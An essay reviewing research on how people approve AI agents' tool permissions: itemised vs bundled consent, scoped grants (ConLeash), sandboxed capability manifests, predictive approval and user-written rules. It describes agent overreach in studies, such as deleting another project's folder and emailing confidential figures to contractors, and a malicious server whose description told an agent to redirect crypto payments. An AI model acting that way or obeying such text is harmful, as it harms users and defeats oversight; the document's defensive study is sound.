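When a reviewer approves a whole tool configuration, a designer can change both what the screen displays and what the reviewer can refuse. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of bundled and itemised approval for AI agents' tools. The nearest evidence comes from phone permissions, cookie notices, code review and advice from AI systems. It suggests that deciding on each item separately can lead people to refuse more, but it provides little information about whether they refuse the right things.

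### One configuration in four formats

The auditor's assistant could ask for approval in at least four ways. In the package format, the screen asks "Install Auditor Assistant?" above two buttons, Install and Cancel, perhaps with a line about files, email and the calendar. The list format shows the six capabilities above the same two buttons. The item format puts Allow and Refuse beside each capability, so the reviewer can produce 64 different configurations (2⁶) instead of two. The stated-need format keeps those buttons and adds a reason for each capability:

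| Capability | Stated need | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the finance folder | The invoices are in this folder | Allow / Refuse |
| Search the whole home directory | Find invoices saved elsewhere | Allow / Refuse |
| Write spreadsheets | Prepare the table of totals | Allow / Refuse |
| Email any address, with attachments | Send the totals to the auditor | Allow / Refuse |
| Run Python | Add up the invoices | Allow / Refuse |
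| Read the calendar | Check when the totals are due | Allow / Refuse |

Each format builds on the one before it, adding first information, then control, then a standard for judging the capability. The standard might help in the email row, where the stated need involves one recipient but the capability covers everyone. It is weaker in the home directory row, where "Find invoices saved elsewhere" sounds sensible, and a reviewer would have to know that the firm keeps all its invoices in the finance folder to reject it.

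### What separate decisions could change

A separate decision about the home directory makes the reviewer go to that line, and perhaps read it. It also makes refusal easier. Suppose that half of all reviewers notice the search capability, whether it appears in a list or as a separate item. With the list, half of those who notice it install the assistant anyway because they need the totals, so the catch rate is 25%. With separate buttons, everyone who notices it can refuse that line and keep the rest, so the catch rate rises to 50% even though nobody has looked more closely. Itemising can therefore prevent harm without improving scrutiny, and counting only refusals doesn't distinguish the two effects.

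Each separate button also has to start switched on or off, and that default determines whether a capability is approved or refused when the reviewer skips it.

Splitting the bundle also has drawbacks. A firm with 20 assistants like this one would face 120 decisions instead of 20, and approval fatigue could cancel out any attention gained from the separate buttons. Reviewers may also refuse something the task needs, such as the finance folder. The assistant then fails, and a person in a hurry may go back and allow everything. Dangerous combinations stay hidden too, because the list has no row for any of the 15 possible pairs of items. *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019) makes this point about phones, where people who understand each permission still find it difficult to work out how several together might threaten their privacy.

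The same paper describes some Android permissions as too fine and others as too coarse. The fine ones refer to technical parts of the phone that mean nothing to most users, while the coarse ones give an app far more access than it needs. Splitting a bundle doesn't help if the separate items are too technical or too broad. For example, the auditor's assistant needs to email one person, but the reviewer can only allow all email or none.

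One recent experiment with agents comes close to the question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. The study compared approving each action, having a model review the actions, and setting standing rules beforehand, one for each category of consequence. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the standing rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative. Setting a rule for each category is a kind of itemised approval in advance, but Yan did not compare it with a single approval covering everything, so the result doesn't show whether splitting the decision helped or hurt.

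### Lists that few people read

Android phones used the list format for years. Before installing an app, people saw the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and then watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. Of the 24 laboratory participants with attention data, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped.

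These figures measure reading, and they are low for a screen that appeared just before every installation. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) cites a study from four years later in which only 13% of participants clicked to view the permissions.

Felt and colleagues also found that only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow. In the laboratory, people looked at the permissions of an app they used and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose app had no such permission, 11 believed that it could send messages. Some inferred this from another permission, such as internet access. To learn from a permission list what a program can't do, the reader has to know which permissions are missing.

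Android's permission headings also misled people. The headings were broad and in large type, and many people judged a permission by the heading above it. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls. For agent tools, headings such as "Files" and "Communication" would shorten a list of 30 capabilities, but readers might judge the heading and skip the capabilities under it.

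In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where the interviewers asked for details, 5 of 25 participants could describe such a case. When those five had to explain what permissions meant, one got none right and another got two out of seven. These two people's refusals are not evidence that they could tell a bad app from a good one, though they may still have avoided bad apps.

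Felt and colleagues advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until people understood permissions better. They expected separate choices to complicate the screen without giving users more control. Their studies didn't test this prediction, because every participant saw the same all-or-nothing list. One objection is that a person who understands only one of six permissions could refuse that one if it had its own button, but with a single yes or no they can refuse it only by giving up the app.

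Android later split the bundle. According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), newer versions dropped the list of permissions shown at installation and instead ask when an app first requests sensitive data. This changed both the number of decisions and their timing, so comparing the old and new systems could not isolate the effect of itemising. However, Android still doesn't ask about permissions it classes as normal, which it grants at installation, and their details are many clicks away from the install button, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026).

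### Cookie notices and the power of the default

Research on cookie notices has compared formats directly. European law requires a website to get the visitor's consent before storing cookies (tracking files) that the site doesn't strictly need. Some notices ask for one answer, and others list purposes or companies separately.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested nine cookie notices on about 36,000 visitors to a German shopping website. The site rotated the notices, so about 4,000 visitors saw each one. Some notices offered only Accept and Decline. Others had a checkbox for each category of cookie or for each company, with the boxes either all empty or all ticked at the start.

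Among visitors who made a choice on the category notice, 0.16% accepted every category when the boxes started empty, and 83.55% did when they started ticked. Both versions had the same items and the same number of possible decisions. In data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices, covering three million decisions across 2,000 websites, 5.6% accepted when the boxes started empty and 98.8% when they started ticked. With Accept and Decline buttons, more visitors accepted than declined.

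Separate items cut acceptance to almost nothing when the boxes started empty and left it very high when they started ticked. In both versions, most people submitted the form as they found it. Visitors took a median of 7 to 8 seconds to answer an itemised notice and 4 to 5 seconds to answer a simpler one, a difference of about three seconds for five or six extra choices. A small minority did use the controls, since 1% to 4% of all visitors chose to allow at least one company when the boxes started empty.

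An agent's configuration that starts with every capability switched off would look very safe by this measure. Someone who pressed Continue immediately would refuse the home directory search, but also the finance folder. The comparison with cookies also fails here, because a website usually works after the visitor declines cookies, while an assistant without its capabilities does not. People would soon learn to switch capabilities on, and might look for a button that switches on all of them.

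Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, did offer such a button. Forty people in the United States, mostly students, used a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited during their normal browsing. Each person answered 32 notices, four for each of eight designs. Four of the designs always had buttons to accept or reject everything, and differed in whether the first page also listed purposes, companies, both or neither.

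Listing the items on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. But participants consented to a specific selection in only 17 of the study's 1,280 answers, so nearly all of the fall must have come from people who refused everything. The list seems to have put people off the whole package. Many can't have read much of it, since participants left the scrollable lists untouched on 384 of 560 occasions.

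The position of the button for rejecting everything mattered at least as much as itemising. Consent rose by 22 to 23 points when that button was missing from the first page. An itemised screen for agent tools would probably still work as a bundle for most people if it offered "Allow all" prominently and hid the individual switches behind "Customise".

Both cookie studies measured refusal. Neither planted a harmful company among harmless ones, so there was no correct answer for anyone to detect.

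### Whether a reason helps people refuse the right things

The stated-need format assumes that people judge a capability by asking what it is for. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) provides good evidence that they do. The researchers gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a permission, and after a week showed them screenshots of what they had been doing at some of those moments. Participants guessed which permission the app had used, learned the right answer, and then said whether they would have blocked it.

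Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked 79 of the 149 because the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed his location. Participants were also more willing to block requests from apps running out of sight (43%) than from apps they could see (29%).

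People often didn't know which permission was being requested. They guessed correctly for 44% of the requests they would have allowed and only 24% of those they would have blocked, when random guessing among five options would give 20%. However, Wijesekera and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between guessing correctly and wanting to block. Android users who accepted the permission list at installation had formally agreed to all of these requests.

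The study asked participants which permission requests they would have refused, without actually blocking any, and Wijesekera and colleagues point out that participants may often have been wrong about what an app needed. Asking people at the moment of use would show them the context of each request, but apps requested sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour per person, which is too often to prompt them each time. An itemised decision made in advance lacks most of that context, and stating why each permission is needed is an attempt to restore some of it.

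Reasons can also persuade people to approve a request. Wijesekera and colleagues cite a study by Tan and others, which found that people were significantly more likely to grant iPhone permission requests when developers had added a sentence explaining them. This is welcome when the app needs the data, but a sentence such as "find invoices saved elsewhere" could just as easily win approval for an excess capability. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project behind the Chrome browser, says that people think about what they will be able to do if they allow something, and much less about technical capabilities. A reason might therefore persuade them by describing the benefit they already have in mind.

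Much therefore depends on who writes the reason. The vendor has an interest in approval, but an administrator who writes down what the task requires before seeing the vendor's list does not, and can leave the second column blank where they see no need. An empty cell beside "Search the whole home directory" would probably prompt more doubt than a warning would, though nobody has tested this.

Smaller items could raise approvals for a better reason: they are safer. In *OAuthHub* (2026), people considered requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability to access data in their online accounts. More than 90% understood that the usual request gave the app full access to the personal data involved. They said they would be more likely to approve a restricted version. The study measured intentions, and every request came from a familiar company, so it doesn't show whether people would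 notice an unnecessary item among the restricted ones.

### Making people think before they answer

An Allow button on every line is also a way to slow people down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes cognitive forcing functions, which are techniques that interrupt quick judgements so that people reason more carefully. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, and include checklists.

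Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such techniques on people making decisions with AI advice. The techniques reduced overreliance (following the advice when it is wrong) significantly more than simply explaining the advice did. The researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, so their study comes closer to measuring correct detection than the phone or cookie studies do. Accepting a wrong recommendation corresponds to approving an unsafe request.

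Designs that improved people's decisions tended to be ones they trusted and liked less. The benefit also went disproportionately to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An itemised screen might likewise help a careful administrator but only irritate someone who wants the assistant running quickly. Six Allow buttons are also a weak forcing function, because a person can press them all without reading anything.

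Code review with a checklist is a closer parallel to approving a list of items, since a checklist breaks one general question into several specific ones. *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) studied how security instructions and checklists might help developers detect vulnerabilities.

Studies of tool configurations also need to test instructions and itemised lists separately. Otherwise, they may credit itemising with an effect that has a simpler cause. Putting a Refuse button beside each item suggests that some items should be refused, and that suggestion alone might make people more alert. If so, adding a sentence above the ordinary list, such as "check whether the task needs each of these", could work about as well while requiring only one decision.

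### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of the four formats and give everyone the same instruction about security. Participants would be administrators, developers and others who configure agents. Each would review 60 configurations, with a description of the task beside each one. In 54 of them, the task would justify everything in the configuration. Of the other six, three would contain a planted capability that the task doesn't need, and three would contain a planted dangerous pair of capabilities.

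Test configurations with excess capabilities are fairly easy to prepare. Zhao and colleagues made 56 of the configurations in their benchmark by listing the minimum capabilities a task needs, adding ones it doesn't need and shuffling the order. Because the right answers are known in advance, this method avoids the disagreements that arose when models judged real configurations. However, 62% of the capabilities in those 56 configurations were excess, and the experiment would need far fewer to keep dangers rare.

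It is harder to test whether people notice a risky pair of capabilities. Each capability should be useful for the task, and only the combination should be dangerous. For example, an assistant that updates a shop's website might be able to read customer records, so that it can count the customers, and to publish pages without anyone checking them. With both capabilities, it could publish the records. Refusing either one would count as a catch, provided the assistant could still do its job. The harmless configurations would have to include each capability without the other, so that a person who never lets an agent publish anything would be counted as making false refusals as well as catches.

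The item formats should also start with no answer selected and require one on every line, because the cookie studies show that a default can easily outweigh everything else. Participants should earn a bonus for assistants that work and lose money for those that could leak data. Without the bonus, they would give up nothing by refusing everything. The researchers should score each capability separately in every format.

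The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose that people approve 55% of unsafe cases in one format and 40% in another. The figure of 55% is what Hossain and colleagues found for short descriptions of single actions, so for whole configurations it is only a guess. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

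n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the significance level and the power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates.

Six judgments by one person are not independent, because a careless person tends to be careless every time. If the judgments correlate at 0.1, the number needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, to about 255. At six judgments per person, each group needs 43 people, for a total of 172 across the four groups.

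This covers only one comparison of two formats. Other aims need more people:

| Aim or assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| One comparison, 55% against 40%, six unsafe cases each | 43 |
| Three planned comparisons, each format with the next | 57 |
| Excess capabilities alone, or pairs alone (three cases each) | 68 |
| Judgments within a person correlate at 0.3 | 71 |
| A smaller fall, from 55% to 47% | 153 |
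| One unsafe case per person | 170 |

Testing pairs of capabilities separately is worth the extra participants. Itemising should help most with excess capabilities, because each has its own line, and least with pairs, which don't. If itemising reduced approvals of both equally, the likelier explanation would be that it made people more suspicious in general. The study could check this by measuring how often people refuse harmless capabilities, which it would do quite precisely with 54 harmless configurations per person.

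The last row of the table concerns how realistic the rate of unsafe cases is. Six unsafe cases in 60 is a rate of 10%, which is well below the rate in most experiments so far but probably well above the rate in ordinary work. One unsafe case in 50 lowers the rate to 2%, but the study then needs 680 people across the four groups. A sensible compromise might be to run the larger version only for the two formats that did best.

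The researchers could add one question at the end to test whether separate items improve scrutiny or just make refusal easier. After the final configuration, which would contain a planted capability, every participant would see the full list of capabilities and mark any the task did not need. People in the package format would be seeing that list for the first time, so the useful comparison is between the list and item formats. If both of these groups marked the planted capability equally often but the item group had refused it more often, the separate buttons would have made it easier for people to act on their doubts without making them more likely to have doubts.

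## What do scoped permissions and capability manifests change?

Even with separate buttons, the auditor assistant's reviewer can only allow all email or none. A scoped permission narrows what an approval covers. The reviewer can approve emailing files from the finance folder to the auditor, and any other email needs a new decision.

Many existing permissions are far broader than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common type of GitHub access key that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The agent gets all of this access even if it only has to read one bug report.

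The principle of least privilege is to grant no more access than a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, which details it may put in a call, and how much data it gets back. "Always allow" buttons usually apply to a whole tool, whereas scoped permissions also cover the details of the call.

### How ConLeash checks a call

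Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent's application and its MCP servers and checks every tool call before it runs. It describes each call by four properties:

- input scope: one file, its folder, or anywhere on the computer
- output destination: for example, the agent's own working text or an internet address
- sensitivity: whether the data is private
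- effects: reading, writing, deleting or running programs

An approval sets a boundary on all four. If a call has input scope i, destination o, sensitivity s and effects E, and an approved boundary has i′, o′, s′ and E′, the call is inside the boundary when

i ≤ i′, o ≤ o′, s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′

Here ≤ means "no broader than" and ⊆ means "contained in". All four conditions must hold, so permission to read a folder does not include permission to delete it.

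Suppose the user has approved searches of the finance folder and has also set a fixed rule that files from outside that folder must never go to anyone outside the firm. ConLeash would treat the assistant's next calls as follows:

| Call | Compared with the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the finance folder for March invoices | Inside on all four properties | Runs |
| Search the whole home directory | Broader input scope | Prompts the user |
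| Delete an old invoice | New effect | Prompts the user |
| Email a tax return from the home directory to a stranger | Breaks the fixed rule | Blocked |

If the user had clicked "always allow" for the search tool, the home directory search would have run without a prompt, because it uses the same tool. Some applications can limit such a grant to one project. But Li and colleagues point out that this only controls when the grant applies, so an agent working in that project could still search the home directory.

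When ConLeash prompts the user, it offers approvals of different scopes, such as this file, this folder or the folder above. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls. The rule can include a file pattern to distinguish folders that might have the same four properties, such as the finance folder and a payroll folder beside it. No approval can override a fixed rule.

ConLeash also handles some dangerous combinations of actions. If the assistant compresses a private file, the compressed copy inherits the private label, so a later attempt to email it counts as sending private data.

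However, the labels would not help much with the forbidden attachment in Hossain and colleagues' study. The raw invoice rows and the permitted totals both come from the finance folder and go to the auditor. If the invoices are labeled private, the totals calculated from them inherit that label. ConLeash would therefore probably let both emails through or ask about both.

### How reliably it detects a crossing

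A language model labels each call with the four properties, and ordinary software then checks those labels against the rules. The check always gives the same result for the same labels, so most errors come from the model's labeling.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 scripted sequences of tool calls that a language model wrote from the descriptions of 13 real MCP servers. In 203 sequences every call stayed within the approved boundaries, in 640 the agent went beyond an earlier approval, and in 141 it broke a fixed rule. ConLeash permitted 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 4.6, compared with 1.77 for people using Hossain and colleagues' ledger.

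The comparison favors ConLeash because Li and colleagues determined the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore tests whether the model labels calls consistently, not whether the boundaries match what users want. Even by this standard, ConLeash made at least one wrong decision in 17% of the sequences that used several servers. Some errors were unnecessary prompts, which appeared when the model labelled two similar calls differently. ConLeash also missed violations of rules that its policy language cannot express, such as a ban on inviting people from outside the company to meetings.

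Labelling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call, while checking the rules takes about 8 milliseconds. Over a 100-call session, labelling would take nearly eight minutes, though Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing labels in advance would remove most of the delay.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of those (95.5%). An "always allow" grant for the whole tool detects none, by design. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped six. They don't consider this a fault, because the reviewer checks for actions that are risky in themselves and doesn't track what the user approved earlier.

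Many of the 291 crossings may have been harmless, since an agent that moves to a new folder crosses a boundary whether or not the user wants it there. In one worrying case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the crossings the developers would have refused, so the 95.5% doesn't measure how often ConLeash catches dangerous requests. They also don't report how often ConLeash would have interrupted the other 1,144 calls.

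### What the user study measured

One study compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts that offered Allow, Deny and Always Allow. Sixteen people each reviewed recorded tool calls in six tasks, three with ConLeash and three with the ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request. In one of these, it emailed a project update to a client as asked, then sent confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

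With ConLeash, 46.3% of decisions were standing grants limited to a boundary, while with the ordinary prompts, 13.3% were standing grants for the whole tool. Li and colleagues argue that this improved security, because every grant under ConLeash had a limit. A scoped grant is safer than one for the whole tool, but most decisions with the ordinary prompts were not standing grants, and someone who clicks "allow" once will see another prompt next time.

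Li and colleagues reply that people who keep clicking "allow" are not necessarily safer, since only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully. That is plausible, and the study could have tested it, because participants saw risky requests with both kinds of prompt and the software logged every decision. But the published results cover choices, ratings and preferences, not the share of risky requests that people refused. The study therefore shows that people use scoped grants when offered them, but it does not show that the format helps them notice danger.

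Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and participants were more comfortable that later actions would stay within what they had intended (a median rating of 5 out of 5, compared with 3). A researcher moderated every session by video, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The preference does match Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey, in which practitioners were generally more comfortable granting bounded access.

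When an action crosses a boundary, the user still has to make the right decision. Suppose ConLeash prompts the user for 95.5% of dangerous crossings. If users refuse 13.6% of these prompts, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they stop 13% of the dangerous crossings. If they refuse 75.8%, as the volunteers with the ledger did, they stop 72%. Both refusal rates come from other prompts, so the true figure could be higher or lower. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls in the study run under earlier approvals, and people may be more attentive when fewer prompts appear and each one means that something has changed. But a user in a hurry may pick the widest boundary on offer.

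### Manifests and the sandbox

ConLeash can check a request to run Python, but it doesn't control what the program does once it is running. That requires a sandbox, and somebody has to specify what the sandbox allows. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses a capability manifest, which lists what a tool or agent may do in a form that software can read and enforce. Each MCP server comes with a manifest containing a short description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files or making outgoing network connections.

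The manifest limits the kinds of access a server can have, and the user then specifies what that access covers. If a server's manifest includes reading files, the user chooses the folder, in this case the finance folder. The server runs in a container, a type of sandbox, and can't reach the rest of the home directory. A script the server starts has the same limits. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

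Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with malicious servers, and it blocked all nine attacks that tried to reach system resources beyond the granted permissions. One came from a map server that secretly sent requests to a different address. AgentBound could not stop a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments used a permitted connection. For the same reason, it could limit the auditor's assistant to the firm's email provider but not, as ConLeash could, to the auditor's address. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests and a tester granted the permissions, so the tests measure how well AgentBound enforces a sensible approval but not how often users would give one.

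### How accurate are generated manifests?

Few developers will write manifests by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them. One model reads a server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities the server needs, with a reason for each. It does this five times, and a second model merges the drafts into one manifest. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular MCP servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25.

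For 48 of the servers, a member of the team also wrote a manifest by hand. Each manifest covered 17 capabilities, and the generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). Most entries are easy to get right, though, because few servers use capabilities such as a microphone or Bluetooth. If these 48 servers resemble the full 296, a program that gave every server the same three common capabilities (outgoing connections, reading files, and reading environment variables, which are settings a program gets from the system) would match up to about 93% of entries. Exact matches are a more informative measure, and 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the handwritten ones.

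Compared with the human version, the generated manifests left out a capability 23 times and added an extra one 6 times. Most of the errors were therefore the safer kind, because in AgentBound a missing capability makes part of the server stop working, while an extra one lets the server do more than it should.

Bühler and colleagues also sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review, and 74% got no reply. Developers accepted 17 as correct and complete, rejected 4 as inaccurate, and were still discussing another 4. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 92%. The developers who didn't reply might have judged the manifests differently.

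The objections were mostly to excessive permissions. One developer said that a server did not need to read files because it worked only with online services. Another wanted the server to have access only to the environment variables it uses, since they often include passwords and access keys. Some suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, which would let a user refuse an optional one without breaking the server. Nobody reported a missing capability. However, many acceptances were as brief as "All seems correct!", so some developers may have approved the list without examining it.

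### An accurate list and the needs of the task

Even a perfect manifest describes only the server, not what the task needs. AgentBound treats reading the finance folder and searching the home directory as the same capability, so the same manifest would be equally accurate for either. The manifest also does little to help users pick out a suspicious server, because many servers have the same broad capabilities. According to the generated manifests, 74.1% of the 296 servers read files and 83.1% make outgoing connections, so at least 57% do both. Users can make a broad capability safe by choosing a narrow folder, but they still have to compare that access with what the task needs, and the two judges in CatchBench often disagreed on that comparison.

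Software could attempt that comparison when someone assigns the work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can calculate the permissions for each task from that text, the agent's role and the organisation's policies. An agent cannot misuse an access key it never receives. But the text may be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could also lead such a system to grant more than the user intended. The paper recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

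People seem to refuse more often when they recognise that a task doesn't need something. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people in the United States imagined they were training a personal assistant. They first chose the tools and data it would need for certain requests, then answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data, such as a passport number when booking a trip. Five of these questions included data the request didn't need, and every question warned that some data might be unnecessary.

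Participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Recognising that a request is excessive may therefore make people much more likely to refuse, without guaranteeing that they will, although the two figures cover different mixtures of people and data. Participants made decisions about individual pieces of data in imagined situations, so refusal rates for whole tool configurations could be quite different.

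### Predicting what the user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues used these answers to build a system that predicts a user's decisions, so that it can make some of them without asking the user. A language model receives the user's earlier decisions, some information about their background and attitude to privacy, and suggestions based on people who made similar choices.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but if it decided only those, the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any earlier decisions from the person and 77.7% with the decisions from one to four queries. Since 69% of the decisions in the data were to share, always predicting "share" would be slightly more accurate than the system is for a new user.

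The system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests people had refused. It was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details (59.1%), though in most of those errors it withheld data the user would have shared.

The test also left out more than half of participants' decisions about data the task needed. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no with a request to be asked again next time, but Wu, Yang and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often the system would have made decisions that people had asked to make themselves.

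A more basic problem is that the system counts as correct whenever it agrees with the user, even if the user chose badly. Nearly all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. Someone who approves three searches of the home directory to get rid of the prompts may lead such a system to allow the fourth without a prompt. The user then has no chance to notice the mistake, and the system gets no feedback that it was wrong. Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approvals may not reflect a stable preference. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update their rules from users' runtime decisions but give users no way to prevent or undo the updates.

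Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest leaving decisions to the user when the system is uncertain, and letting users revoke permissions and correct errors. Revocation would help users who discover a mistake. Relying on the system's confidence is a weaker safeguard, because the system predicted consistent people best, and someone who approves everything without reading is perfectly consistent. Designers could instead keep the system from learning from approvals given within a second, and use planted requests to identify users whose approvals are worth learning from.

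## Can advance rules or automated reviewers take over part of the decision?

People can hand over part of the decision by writing rules that decide whole kinds of action before the agent starts, or by letting an automated reviewer judge each action as it comes up. An August 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both with ordinary runtime approval. People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions, mainly because their rules kept leaving the decision to them.

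### One day under three kinds of supervision

Yan paid US adults who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. The user's goals for the day required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those goals. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and deleting an old timesheet.

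One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model screened the actions in advance, allowing 8 to run and leaving 10 for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

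| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final sample | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Writing rules saved about 13 seconds compared with approving everything, but the 95% interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving might grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once.

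Yan randomly assigned the first 100 people who finished, then recruited more people only for the rules group because it was so small. After exclusions, the initial sample had 94 people, of whom 16 wrote rules. Their rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automated review (4.4 to 33.5). In the final sample of 113, the differences were 20.1 and 14.5 points, and only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Equal random assignment would very rarely leave one group with 16 of 94 people, so more people may have given up in the rules group. Those who stayed might then differ from the people in the other two groups.

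The assistant completed 94.1% of the required actions when people had to approve every action and 96.9% with automated review. In the initial sample, the share with participants' own rules was 3.8 points higher than with approval of every action. The rules group therefore let through more actions of every kind. If a blocked required action counts as a false refusal, d′ is about 1.8 for approval of every action, 2.0 for automated review and 1.6 for the rules in the initial sample. These values are close, which suggests that the rules increased leniency more than they impaired judgement. The comparison is rough because 16 people is a small sample and some required actions ran automatically in two of the groups.

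The figure for automated review also depends partly on participants' decisions, because the model could allow an action or pass it to a participant, but couldn't block it. The model passed on all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 required ones, and participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three required actions.

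### What the rules settled and what they passed back

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions between them, and the rules dealt with those actions as follows:

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
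| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Nine in ten overreach actions that ran did so because a participant approved them at a prompt. Participants working under their own rules approved 66.8% of overreach prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about every action. If they had approved at the lower rate, only about 95 of the 245 actions would have run, and the rules would have blocked as much overreach as asking about every action did.

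The two approval rates don't show that writing rules made people more permissive at the prompt, because the two groups saw different prompts. People who set "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the 66.8% leaves out the strongest objectors. Counting automatic blocks as refusals and automatic runs as approvals gives 60.4%, so the difference in prompts may explain about six points of the 26-point gap. One possible reason for the rest is that people who had just asked the assistant to check with them saw the prompt as a sign that it was behaving well, but Yan didn't collect people's reasons for their decisions.

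Before the task, all participants said how an assistant should handle eight similar situations. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts were for actions the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, since twelve dollars of travel insurance is easier to accept than an unspecified purchase. Overreach in this experiment was also fairly mild. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some would probably want a real assistant to make it. But the gap remains when the call is excluded, with approval rates of 61% and 32%.

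People had good reason to choose "ask" with these categories. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" because they couldn't know what would come up that day. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient or the amount, which would resemble the scoped grants in ConLeash. An interface could also show people in advance which actions would still prompt them under an "ask" rule.

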